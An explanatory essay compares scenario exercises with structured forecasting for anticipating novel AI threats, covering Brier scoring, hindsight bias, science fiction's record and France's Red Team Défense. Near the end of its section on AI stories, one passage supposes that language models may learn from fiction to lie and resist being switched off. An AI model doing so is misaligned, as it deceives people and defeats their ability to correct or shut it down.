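# Do narrative scenario exercises anticipate novel AI threats better than structured forecasting?

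## What is being compared, and how anticipation can be scored

Governments, armies and companies try to anticipate dangers in two main ways. In a scenario exercise, people write, discuss or act out a story of a possible future, usually without giving it a probability. In structured forecasting, people assign probabilities to the possible answers to precisely worded questions, and someone later determines the outcomes and scores the forecasts. The hardest test for either method is a novel threat, a kind of harm with no close precedent, because past frequencies are little guide to it. An example is the first cyberattack that artificial intelligence (AI) systems planned and carried out by themselves.

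Which method gives better warning depends partly on the facts and partly on what "anticipating" a threat means and how one scores it. People who argue about this often have different definitions or scoring methods in mind.

### What each method produces

*Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes the form of scenario exercise common in business. Planners develop a small set of contrasting stories about plausible futures and work out what each would mean for the organisation, without trying to predict which will happen. *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) presents the planners' argument that there are so many possible futures that one can speak only of plausibility. Forecasters disagree and assign probabilities to possible futures.

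*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, an AI scenario exercise from RAND, an American policy research organisation. Participants, chaired by a simulated National Security Advisor, first learned that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI here means, roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked the government for support. The runs produced arguments and recommendations. Participants wanted the government to be able to check technical claims about AI, and those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response. The published summary gives no estimate of how likely any of this is.

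*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), another RAND publication, gives an example of a forecasting question: will an AI system score above 90% on MMLU by 2025? MMLU tests knowledge in 57 subjects, and the model GPT-4 had reached 86.4% on it in 2023. A forecaster answers with a probability, perhaps 80%, which is scored once the outcome is known. An official who reads that forecast learns how likely the event is but not what to do about it, while one who has sat through Two Moonshots learns something about what to do but not how likely the event is.

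### Four jobs

Anticipating a threat can mean identifying it, judging how likely it is, predicting when it will happen, or getting someone to act on it. A method may be good at one of these and useless at the others.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible catastrophes into events that nobody has imagined, events that people have imagined but that have not occurred, and events that have already happened. An event in the first group has to be named, or described, before anyone can put a probability on it. The paper quotes a detailed description from a 2024 request to American insurers under the federal terrorism insurance programme. The insurers had to estimate their losses from a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, given the weight of explosive, the quantity of radioactive caesium and the wind direction. The passage they received did not say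 how likely the attack was.

Ordinary language is close to useless for stating how likely something is. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, depending on context. Stories can also mislead, because people sometimes rate a detailed story as more likely than one of its parts, which it cannot be (the conjunction fallacy).

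Timing matters because a warning without a date can never be proved wrong. Tetlock and colleagues list "it will happen eventually" among the standard excuses of forecasters whose predictions haven't come true. Tournament questions rule out this excuse by setting a deadline, as in a 2011 question on whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012.

Both methods have a poor record of prompting action. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking*, a proposal from a group that wants to reform US foreign policymaking, cites a study finding that policymakers essentially ignored the forecasts from a tournament run by US intelligence. Part of the reason, according to Sarma and colleagues, is that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. On the narrative side, the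 National Academies' *Futures Thinking and Forecasting Technology Surprise* (2026) found that the US Army's Mad Scientist Initiative, which collects imaginative futures, had no pipeline for turning them into real-world solutions.

### Scoring probabilities

A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about a fifth of the events they give a 20% chance occur. Judging this takes many questions, because a single 20% event that occurs doesn't show whether the forecaster is well or poorly calibrated.

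The usual overall measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, summed over the possible outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. In an example from *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014), a forecaster gives an event a 90% probability, and therefore gives 10% to its not happening.

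- If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.
- If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62.

Lower scores are better. A score of 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5 on each one.

Statisticians call the rule "proper" because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.42, reporting 90% gives 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1.62 = 0.50, and reporting 100% gives 0.60. Exaggeration worsens the expected score, and so does excessive caution.

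Besides calibration, the score rewards forecasts that separate likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose there are 100 questions and 20 of the events happen. A forecaster who answers 20% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.32. A second forecaster gives 80% on 20 questions, of which 16 happen, and 5% on the other 80, of which four happen. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but gets a better score of 0.14.

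That 20% is a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Good forecasters usually start from one and adjust. For Berlusconi, one could ask how often prime ministers with shaky majorities fall within a few months. With a novel threat, it is unclear which past events to count. Someone estimating the chance of the first AI-designed pandemic might start from the frequency of natural pandemics, laboratory accidents or bioterrorist attacks, and each gives a different number.

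Brier scores reflect real differences in skill. Mellers and colleagues analysed 199 questions from a forecasting tournament sponsored from 2011 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. They grouped the top 2% of the first year's forecasters, the "superforecasters", into teams. In the second year, the superforecasters' Brier scores averaged 0.25 on forecasts made in a question's first week and 0.07 on those made in its last. Untrained people working alone averaged 0.46 and 0.26.

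But the questions stayed open for only 102 days on average. Sarma and colleagues warn that skill at that range may not carry over to vaguer questions about the distant future. Nobody had a track record of predicting the arrival of AGI when they wrote, because it is a single event that had not yet happened. They cite an older analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from non-experts' forecasts or from past failed predictions.

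Another weakness is that forecasters get almost no credit for taking rare catastrophes seriously. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening this year, and one forecaster gives it 2% while another gives it 0%. If it happens, the first scores 1.92 and the second a slightly worse 2. Averaged over a tournament of 200 questions, that difference comes to 0.0004, whereas the gap between superforecasters and untrained individuals was about 0.2. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) argues more generally that the usual measures do too little to penalize forecasters who ignore extreme risks and give little reward to those who foresee them.

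### Scoring lists of threats

A set of stories without probabilities has no Brier score, but one can still count hits and misses and calculate two useful fractions. Coverage is the share of actual threats that the exercise described before they arrived. Precision is the share of the threats it described that later arrived.

Suppose an exercise in 2016 lists 40 threats for the next ten years. By 2026, ten new threats have arrived, and six of them were on the list. Coverage is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Precision is 6 out of 40, or 15%. The other 34 entries are false alarms, at least for that period, and the exercise missed four threats.

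Listing more threats can raise coverage, so the 60% is misleading on its own. If the same team added another 160 threats and caught three of the four it had missed, coverage would rise to 90% but precision would fall to 4.5%. An official would then have 200 dangers to prepare for and no way to rank them. Vague entries also inflate coverage, since "criminals misuse AI" will match almost anything.

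Even the original 60% has to be compared with chance. If there were 100 conceivable threats of the same breadth and the team had picked its 40 at random, it would have caught four of the ten on average, and six or more about 15% of the time. So six hits is better than the chance average, but not by enough to rule out luck.

Low precision is not always a fault, either. If the team gave each of its 40 threats a 15% chance of arriving, the six arrivals match its expectations perfectly. If it thought every threat was probable, it was badly overconfident. Without stated probabilities, nobody can tell which is true. A long list of unlikely disasters may also be worth having if each would be terrible and is cheap to guard against.

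Structured forecasting is also weakest on coverage, because a Brier score measures accuracy only on the questions asked. A forecaster can win a tournament even if none of its questions covers that year's most important new threat.

The way organisers choose questions makes this more likely. In the IARPA tournament, which the Good Judgment Project and its superforecasters won, organisers picked questions to which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. A similar rule appears in a prompt printed in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026). It requires an AI agent that turns news articles into questions to propose ones on which a good forecast would fall between 5% and 95%. Such rules are sensible for finding out who forecasts well, since near-certainties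 hardly separate good forecasters from bad ones. But they also exclude any threat that most people think almost impossible, and many novel threats seem that way until they happen.

### Hindsight

People usually claim foresight, for themselves or for a favourite author, after the event, when they already know what to look for. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, is the classic demonstration of how much that knowledge distorts judgment. Students in Israel read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some read only the passage. For the others, the experimenter added a sentence stating how things had turned out. Different groups were given different outcomes, most of them false.

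Students who were not told the ending gave a British victory a 34% probability on average, compared with 57% among those told that the British had won. Reporting an outcome raised the probability people gave it in all 24 such comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. When Fischhoff asked people in a second experiment to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, the increase was still 9.2 points.

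Attempts to replicate the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications, lists a successful one from 2021 with 890 participants and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The wider evidence for hindsight bias is stronger. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the bias in a wide variety of experiments and real-world settings, from clinical diagnosis to patent disputes, and reports that warning people about it has no discernible effect. So a reader of an old scenario about a danger that has since arrived will probably find it more prophetic than it looked at the time, even if they know about the bias.

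Hindsight selection is a separate fault: judging a method by successes picked out after the outcome is known, without counting its failures. The National Academies admit that their own list of science fiction's successes was chosen this way. Forecasters can make the same mistake by citing only the one question on which they beat the experts.

### What a fair contest would need

Fixing the record before anyone knows the outcome would address both faults. Two groups of similar people would start on the same day with the same information. One would write scenarios. The other would write and answer its own forecasting questions, because organisers who wrote the questions would be naming the threats for it. Both groups would deposit everything they produced, including drafts they thought silly. Some years later, judges who had seen neither record would list the threats that had emerged. Other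 judges would then compare that list with both records without knowing which group had written which.

Such a design compares both groups over the same period and on the same threats, fixes their records in advance, and counts all failures. It would give coverage and precision for both groups, but Brier scores only for the forecasters, unless the scenario writers agreed to attach probabilities, which many would refuse to do on principle.

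Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts help shape the events they predict. This complicates counting failures, because a warning that people heed may prevent the harm and then be recorded as a false alarm. The judges would have to look for signs of this, and would sometimes be guessing.

Parts of this design have been tried. RAND's *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap* applies two methods to one subject, China's efforts to build its own chip-printing machines. But the methods are a Delphi panel, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds, and a forecasting crowd, so neither uses narrative scenarios. No published study comparing scenario exercises with structured forecasts appears to meet all four conditions, so the comparison has to rest on records that each fail to meet at least one.

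## The predictive record of science fiction

People who want organisations to use more storytelling often start from the successes of science fiction. Maibakh's presentation *Technologies of the Future in Post-1990 Science Fiction*, from HSE University in Russia, opens with Ray Bradbury, whose 1953 novel *Fahrenheit 451* imagined screens on living-room walls, and then turns to companies and armed forces that have hired novelists. Advocates reason that if writers with no formal method foresaw technologies decades ahead, stories should help with threats too.

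### Famous hits and misses

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Prediction* lists the usual examples, many of them weapons. H. G. Wells described the tank in 1903, bombing from the air in 1908 and, "more or less", the atom bomb in *The World Set Free* (1914). Cleve Cartmill's "Deadline", a story about an atomic bomb, appeared in the magazine *Astounding* in March 1944, 17 months before Hiroshima. Nevil Shute's novel *No Highway* (1948) was about the danger of metal fatigue in aircraft, and metal fatigue caused several crashes shortly after he wrote it.

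"Deadline" is less impressive as a prediction than it looks, because by March 1944 the United States had been working on the bomb for well over a year and atomic weapons had been commonplace in science fiction since the 1920s. In Robert Cromie's *The Crack of Doom* (1895), a mad scientist proposes to destroy the Earth with the energy stored in matter. Shute's novel comes closest to a useful warning, because it described a specific fault in a kind of machine that people were already using.

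Science fiction's failed predictions are just as well known. Writers missed the transistor, and they were so taken with robots that they hardly noticed computers until computers were becoming common. They were right that people would go to the Moon but wrong about how. In Robert Heinlein's early fiction, private companies built most of the Moon rockets, and in a 1947 novel teenage boys built one in a backyard. Isaac Asimov's story predicting that nobody would ever climb Everest came out seven months after Hillary and Tenzing had reached the top, according to Big Issue.

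In the early record, stories of future wars come closest to a list of threats. Before 1914 several writers described a war between Britain and Germany, which counts towards coverage, but others had Britain fighting many other countries. Most of the stories centred on an invasion across the Channel that never took place, so an official who believed the ones about Germany would still have prepared for war in the wrong place.

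According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, for every correct prediction a dozen were wrong, or right only if one stretches the facts. That would mean about 8% of predictions were correct, but the dozen is an impression, and few people have tried to count.

### Attempts to count

Genrikh Altshuller, a Soviet engineer who also wrote science fiction under the name Altov, compiled the most ambitious catalogue of science fiction ideas. In *The Power of Fantasy*, he explains that he began this register of ideas from contemporary science fiction in 1964, and that it grew to 12 classes, 75 subclasses, 406 groups and 2,360 subgroups. He hoped to learn from it when fictional ideas succeed. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Altov, Genrikh* describes the register as "mammoth" and unpublished. If published, it would give the total number of ideas with which to compare the number of successes.

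In a much smaller count attributed to Altshuller, 64 of 108 predictions by Verne (59%) have come true. Kondrashov's quiz encyclopedia entry, *How many of Jules Verne's predictions came true?*, attributes the same numbers to unnamed "experts" and gives no rule for deciding which predictions came true. Altshuller's own description of the register includes neither the numbers nor such a rule.

The 59% means little without a rule for what counts as a success. Kondrashov's examples of success include television, the escalator, organ transplants and a flight to the Moon. Verne's lunar travellers left the Earth in a shell fired from an enormous gun, so his prediction is a hit if the test is only whether people have flown to the Moon, but a miss if his method also had to work. Over 108 such decisions, two sensible judges could reach very different percentages.

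Wells's record is better documented. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* summarises a 2007 article in *The Futurist* by Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst. Crabtree judged about 80% of the dozens of predictions in Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) at least partly right and 60% "extremely accurate", so a quarter of the successes fell short of the stricter standard. Wells was also an obvious choice, since few people would bother to score a forgotten author whose forecasts had failed. Because *Anticipations* is a book of essays about the coming century, Crabtree's figures show that a science fiction writer could forecast but don't measure the accuracy of his fiction.

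The same is true of the most careful count, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), from the consultancy Arb Research. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, commissioned it. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and a common reply was that past thinkers had been hopeless at predicting the distant future. He wanted to test that claim on people who were not famous for having been right, and chose Asimov, Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke because readers call them the "Big Three" of science fiction.

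That choice removes most of the hindsight selection, though perhaps not all, because Clarke owes part of his fame to a good forecast, his 1945 article about communications satellites.

Arb gathered 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and searched them for predictions with software and by hand. Its scorers then gave each prediction 2 points if it was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was unambiguously wrong. They also rated difficulty:

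- 1: already generally known
- 2: the consensus of experts
- 3: speculative, but in line with a trend
- 4: above the trend, or oddly detailed
- 5: prescient, with no trend to go on

By Arb's strict measure, Asimov was right on 57% of his technology predictions, Clarke on 48% and Heinlein on 36%. Nearly all of the predictions looked at least 30 years ahead. For comparison, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called 100 innovations very likely in 1967, and Rantanen (2007) found that only about 20 of them had happened by 2000.

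Some of the correct predictions were easy to make. Heinlein, for example, got credit for predicting that there would be no time travel. He also predicted both that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold and, elsewhere, that medicine would have conquered colds, cancer and tooth decay.

Arb deliberately excluded fiction, such as Asimov's robots and Clarke's murderous computer. The 57% and 48% therefore show how well three technically literate men did when they stated directly what they expected to happen, not whether stories foresee anything. Such statements are closer to forecasts without probabilities than to a scenario exercise.

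The scores also depend on the scorer. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had language models repeat part of the work on a single newspaper article by Asimov. Arb had found 14 predictions and the model found 15. Ten matched, and the model gave seven of those the same score as Arb. Spicer had already adjusted the instructions a few times to bring the scores closer to Arb's, because the model was generally harsher at first. One article is a tiny sample, but if three scores in ten can change with the scorer, the gap between Asimov's 57% and Clarke's 48% may not mean much.

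### Karnofsky and Luu

Karnofsky concluded that the track record looked "fine". Asimov's was very impressive, Heinlein's was bad and Clarke's was somewhere in between. All three had apparently put very little effort into their predictions. Leech judged that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky argued that if novelists' offhand guesses could do this well, people should take careful work on the future of AI much more seriously.

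The programmer Dan Luu came to a much harsher view of futurists. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones, looked for predictions old enough to check, and found that everyone taken from the list had a poor record. Patrick Dixon was right 10% of the time, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Others, such as Alvin Toffler, had mostly been too vague to score.

Some of the gap between 57% and 7% comes from the choice of people. Luu's futurists tended to apply one or two big ideas to every subject. Kurzweil's was that progress accelerates almost everywhere. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade. The actual gain in the United States was about 0.2 years annually. Relying on an idea like that makes many predictions wrong at once, whereas a novelist's scattered remarks in interviews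 can be wrong independently of one another.

The judge's strictness matters at least as much, as assessments of Kurzweil show. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited him with 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were a year or two off. Luu scored the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited and got 7%. Karnofsky, going by two other assessments, placed Kurzweil between "mediocre" and "fine". They were all judging the same man's predictions, so most of the spread must come from the judges.

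Even a mild disagreement about how to count near misses can change a score substantially. Suppose nine of 20 predictions are right, five are near misses and six are wrong. The hit rate is 45% if near misses count as failures, 60% if the judge drops them and 70% if they count as successes.

A forecaster can also get a high accuracy rate by making safe predictions. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, mostly for very conservative predictions and for betting against other people's bad ones. Arb's difficulty scale only partly solves this problem, because someone still has to judge in hindsight how surprising a prediction would have seemed in 1964. Karnofsky acknowledged that there was no clear benchmark for a good score and that other readers might judge the same list differently.

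Karnofsky and Luu also asked different questions. Karnofsky's was whether long-range prediction is hopeless, and getting about half of a set of fairly hard predictions right is enough to show that it isn't. Luu wanted to know whose methods deserve trust, and added people remembered for good predictions so that there would be some successes to compare with the failures. Luu acknowledged that this could bias the results. One of these people, Steve Yegge, a software engineer who had worked at Amazon and Google, scored 50%. The accurate predictors knew their subjects deeply and tended to learn from their mistakes.

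Luu's answer is more useful to anyone looking for warnings of new threats. It fits Shute, who had spent years as an aeronautical engineer before writing about metal fatigue. But Luu was scoring futurists, so neither side of the dispute has measured how well fiction predicts.

### A hundred predictions by luck

Suppose science fiction writers with no foresight publish 10,000 ideas about the future, each with a 1% chance of resembling something real within 50 years. On average, 100 of them will "come true", and the total will usually fall between 80 and 120. A fan could compile an accurate list of 100 successes, and hardly anyone would remember the other 9,900 ideas.

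The figure of 10,000 is reasonable. Maibakh's team found more than 1,300 invented products in a little over 100 books published since 1990, or roughly 13 per book. At that rate, fewer than 800 books would be enough to reach 10,000.

Luck can also make individual writers look gifted. Maibakh's database includes 105 products from Neal Stephenson. If each idea has a 1% chance of success, a writer with that many ideas has a 65% chance of at least one success and a 9% chance of three or more. Out of 100 such writers, about nine would have three or more successes by luck alone, and journalists would call those nine visionary.

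Whole books rely on this kind of hindsight selection. According to FantLab's contents page, the anthology *Visions of Tomorrow*, subtitled "Science Fiction Predictions that Came True", lists "Deadline" and Wells's tank story under predictions that have already happened. Its editors could have filled it whether or not science fiction has any predictive value.

The arithmetic also doesn't prove that the writers were just lucky, because nobody knows the true chance of an accidental match. At 0.2%, luck would produce about 20 successes, so 100 would be strong evidence of foresight. At 2%, luck would produce about 200, so 100 would be a poor result. A list of successes, however long, isn't enough to tell which case is true.

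The remedy is to choose the works before looking at the outcomes and then count every prediction in them, as Arb did with the essays. Rantanen, a Finnish journalist, applied the same reasoning to TRIZ, Altshuller's method of invention. Rantanen argued that a single successful prediction proves little because ten others may have failed, and therefore published 100 predictions for 2040 so that anyone could check the whole list.

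### Loose matches

Pulp magazines of the 1930s were full of death rays, and some readers now count these as a correct prediction of laser weapons. The Encyclopedia calls this claim "dubious".

Clarke made ten dated predictions for the years 1985 to 2030, including a return to the Moon in 1990 and commercial fusion power in 2000. Rantanen (2007), in *Predicting Innovations for the Years 2020-2060*, counted one success, and only by treating the wrist telephone that Clarke expected in 1990 as a mobile phone. Rantanen still thought the list "rather good", because mobile phones mattered so much. Two predictions whose dates had not yet passed in 2007, cities in space by 2010 and a base on Mars by 2020, have since failed.

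Luu also discusses admirers of the designer Buckminster Fuller who say that he predicted Bitcoin. In an interview, Fuller described a system of accounting in which wealth could only grow, because energy cannot be destroyed. Almost the only resemblance is that Bitcoin's computers use a lot of energy.

Science fiction writers are sometimes credited with predictions because of their reputation rather than anything in their books. Butcher writes in *Verne, Jules-Gabriel, 1828-1905* that Verne's fame often has little to do with his writing, and that many Americans believe he predicted the exploration of the interior of the Earth, which nobody has carried out.

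### Borrowed science and copied fiction

A close match can be weak evidence of foresight if the writer was describing something that already existed. Working submarines existed by the eighteenth century, long before Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea* (1870). According to DW, Verne's gift was for imagining how existing technologies might develop, and he took advice from friends who were engineers. Wells had trained as a scientist, which Smithsonian magazine's *The Many Futuristic Predictions of H.G. Wells That Came True* calls rare among writers of the time.

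Much of the credit in these cases belongs to the scientists. On Arb's scale, a story that repeats what specialists already expect would rate a 2 for difficulty. Such a story may still do some good by spreading a warning that others thought of first, since a minister who would never read a physics journal might read a novel.

A story can also help bring about the technology it seems to predict. Yuri Denisyuk, a Soviet pioneer of holography, was looking for an ambitious project when he remembered Ivan Yefremov's story "Shadow of the Past". In it, light entering through the narrow mouth of a cave has left images of the distant past on a resin-covered wall. Denisyuk wondered whether he could make an image without a lens, and his work on the idea led to holograms. Altshuller quotes him acknowledging Yefremov's part in it "with pleasure". Popular lists now count the story among science fiction's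 predictions.

Altshuller collected such cases because he wanted engineers to read more science fiction. The designer of a power station that generated electricity from the difference in temperature between surface water and deep water said he got the idea from a novel by Verne. The American submarine builder Simon Lake read Verne as a boy, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Ten Inventions Inspired by Science Fiction*. In 1898 Lake's *Argonaut* became the first submarine to operate successfully in the open ocean, and Verne sent him a note of congratulation. The Encyclopedia suggests that the American government might never have been able to spend so much on space flight if science fiction had not made the public want it.

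A story that inspires an invention counts towards coverage because it described the invention beforehand, but it doesn't show that writers can foresee things that would have happened anyway. Engineers copied some inventions from fiction on purpose, whereas few people try to cause a disaster they have read about. The success rate for inventions is therefore a poor guide to the success rate for accidents. This problem doesn't apply to deliberate attacks, since a terrorist can take ideas from a novel as easily as an engineer can.

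Stories, like forecasts, may help prevent what they describe. Writers often mean their stories as warnings, and most of the dystopias they imagined have not happened.

### Stories about AI

Early stories about thinking machines mostly gave them bodies. This was a serious mistake in anticipating threats, because a dangerous program can be copied and run anywhere, so it can harm people far beyond the reach of a robot.

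A few stories did much better. In Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), a fault in one machine on a network of home computers leads the whole network to answer any question, including how to commit a murder without being caught. In Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), a computer fakes the voice and moving image of a political leader who does not exist. The first story closely matches chatbots that give dangerous advice, and the second closely matches deepfakes. No computer networks existed in 1946, so Leinster could not have borrowed the idea from one.

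Even so, people picked out these successes afterwards from an enormous number of stories. Neither author gave a probability or a date that an official could have used. Heinlein's faked politician also serves a rebellion that the reader is supposed to support, so Heinlein foresaw a technology without presenting it as much of a threat.

Whether a science fiction prediction counts as correct can depend heavily on how strict the judge is. In Frederik Pohl's *The Age of the Pussyfoot*, serialised from 1965, everyone carries a "joymaker", a device that combines a telephone, a credit card, an alarm clock, a reference library, a full-time secretary and a pocket bar. A generous reader will see a smartphone with an AI assistant, while a strict one will object that smartphones don't dispense drinks.

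Writers have been turning machines against people since Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which artificial workers rise up and kill nearly all of humanity, but this plot is almost impossible to score as a prediction. "AI turns against humans" is broad enough to cover both a chatbot that insults a customer and a program that breaks into a laboratory's computers. To count as predicting either, a story would need to specify roughly what the system could do, what it had access to and how things went wrong.

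Fiction may also be shaping the AI it describes. Maibakh reports that Google, Microsoft and Apple have hired science fiction writers to develop visions of the future, so some resemblances between novels and products may be deliberate. Fiction could influence AI less deliberately too, because developers train language models on huge amounts of text, including stories about machines that lie to people and resist being switched off. If a model learned to behave that way partly from these stories, they would seem to have predicted a harm they had helped to cause. Their influence would be hard to prove in any particular case, because the training text contains so much else.

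A fair count is possible in principle. Someone could take every story about a thinking machine that one magazine published in the 1950s, list the dangers in each, and have other people check the list against what has happened since. Language models would make this much less work than it was for Arb, whose three authors needed about eight weeks. Spicer's model found more than 70% of the predictions that human readers had found in Asimov's article. But the article stated its predictions more or less openly, and Spicer was unsure whether the approach would work on texts that only imply them. With a short story, the scorer would first have to decide whether the author was making a prediction.

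## France's Red Team Défense, 2019 to 2023

In 2019 the French armed forces ministry asked science fiction writers to invent threats to France. The programme was called Red Team Défense. A red team is a group that thinks like an adversary to expose an organisation's weaknesses. Because the ministry asked for threats, the writers clearly meant to warn, which is often uncertain with a magazine story. The programme ran for four seasons, numbered 0 to 3, and produced eight public scenarios as well as secret ones.

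### Who did what

The ministry's Defence Innovation Agency ran the programme with the armed forces staff, the procurement directorate and the directorate for strategy. Emmanuel Chiva, then the agency's director, explained the division of labour to members of parliament in October 2021 (Assemblée nationale, *Mission d'information de la conférence des présidents sur la résilience nationale*, 2021). The Red Team consisted of about ten writers, scriptwriters and illustrators, all French except one Belgian. The call for applicants drew 1,200 replies.

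Université PSL in Paris recruited the team, organised its work and brought in scientists to advise it. More than 50 experts and scientists took part, according to Université PSL's *A Final Season for Red Team Defense*. The military's Blue Team of officers and officials steered the writers towards useful subjects and worked out how the armed forces should respond to each scenario.

The writers proposed four themes at a time, and the military side chose two. For season 1 it chose "massive asymmetry" and "a world of decoys". Writers with security clearance also worked on secret themes, and the minister could declassify the results afterwards.

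Nicolas Minvielle, who worked with the writers, said their job was to play the villains and imagine scenarios in which French forces lose. *Le programme Red Team de l'armée française, un pari sur la dysperformativité* (Michaud, 2025) also quotes him ruling out scenarios about aliens because the general staff would not pay for anything so frivolous.

### "Chronicle of a Cultural Death Foretold"

This scenario from season 1 begins with online communities that form in the 2020s around a profession, a religion, a shared passion or a neighbourhood. By 2033 there are nearly 2,000 such communities. They develop into "safe spheres", bubbles of augmented reality that change what people see to suit their interests and beliefs. Then a once-in-a-century flood and a terrorist attack happen at the same time, and the army has to evacuate people who no longer perceive the same world as the soldiers. Some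 of these people are hostile to anyone who tries to get them out.

The team also made a video in which a soldier describes coming back from such a mission. Dead bodies had appeared in her field of view alongside advertisements for a holiday paradise.

The Blue Team then took over. When a member of parliament asked how safe spheres could lead to studies in the present, Chiva replied that the responses were classified. He said only that in 2021 the agency was funding a study on a threat from a different scenario, which was also secret. Nobody outside the ministry can tell whether the safe spheres story changed any plans or purchases.

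The scenario can help an officer who plans evacuations prepare for people who disbelieve what soldiers tell them, even if the officer doesn't accept its date, flood or headsets. But it extends a trend already obvious in 2021, and the inquiry's rapporteur remarked that the present was no longer very far from the scenario. It would probably rate a 3 out of 5 on Arb's difficulty scale.

### The technologies

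Michaud lists 16 imaginary technologies in the public scenarios. These are the main ones, with the threat that each story builds on them:

| Season | Scenario | Technologies | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | P-Nation | Space elevator in French Guiana; identity chips holding medical and financial data | Climate refugees and people who refuse the chips form a floating pirate nation |
| 0 | Barbary Pirates 3.0 | NeTAM, a brain interface for directing weapons | Hackers take control of military equipment |
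| 1 | Chronicle of a Cultural Death Foretold | Safe spheres | Civilians and soldiers share no common reality |
| 1 | The Sublime Porte Reopens | Hypersonic weapons; giant shields against them | Permanent instability |
| 2 | After the Carbon Night | Combat suits that harvest the body's energy; mosquito-shaped drones that drain them | Rebels attack an army short of energy |
| 2 | An Ecosystem War | DNA printers; altered gut bacteria | Biological weapons make territory uninhabitable |
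| 3 | The Space Rush | Mining on the Moon and asteroids | Commercial rivalry turns into war in space |
| 3 | Facing the Hydra | Implants that give people instant skills | A whole population becomes an army |

AI is mostly in the background of the scenarios. NeTAM helps military units decide and act, and Chiva connected the safe spheres with AI that can show a false reality. He told the inquiry that manipulated information worried him more than high-intensity war. But none of the 16 entries is an AI system that causes harm by acting on its own. The AI warnings in the public scenarios were about faked realities, which were already a familiar worry, and a hijacked link between soldiers and their weapons.

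Chiva hoped the authors would invent "weapons that do not yet exist" and societies that the ministry would not have thought of, according to Université PSL's *Red Team Defense announces Season 2 scenarios*. But Michaud found that most of the technologies in the scenarios had already appeared in fiction. Arthur C. Clarke wrote about a space elevator in 1979, the safe spheres resemble the virtual world of Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* (1992), and the combat suits recall *Dune* (1965). The French company DNA Script was already promoting the idea of a DNA printer in 2020.

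The scenarios still have value even though their technologies were borrowed, because an old technology can pose a new threat. Novelists had imagined virtual worlds long before anyone asked how an army would evacuate a city full of people living in them. The Red Team mostly added new threats like this one, so it deserves less credit for foresight than if it had also imagined the technologies.

### Why the organisers avoided probabilities

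Roussié, Denis-Rémis and Colas, who helped to run the programme, say in *La Red Team Défense* (2022) that it was meant to widen the range of futures the armed forces considered, whereas the ministry usually aimed to reduce uncertainty. Their reasoning starts from the length of military projects. A nuclear missile submarine takes more than 20 years to develop and then patrols for about 30, so one conceived in 2022 will face the conflicts of the 2070s.

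They argue that conventional foresight works poorly so far ahead. They cite a historical analysis of the US Army's projections since 1945, which found that most had failed. Planners stay too close to their own experience, and many methods weight past events so heavily that they leave little room for a sudden break. The writers therefore started from hypotheses considered unthinkable and followed the consequences to an extreme.

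These are good reasons to distrust a precise forecast for 2060, but weaker reasons to do without probabilities altogether, because a writer can invent a pirate nation freely and someone else can later judge whether its chance is nearer 1% or 0.01%. An official who can afford to prepare for only one of two scenarios, the Hydra or the ecosystem war, needs a judgment like this, even a rough one.

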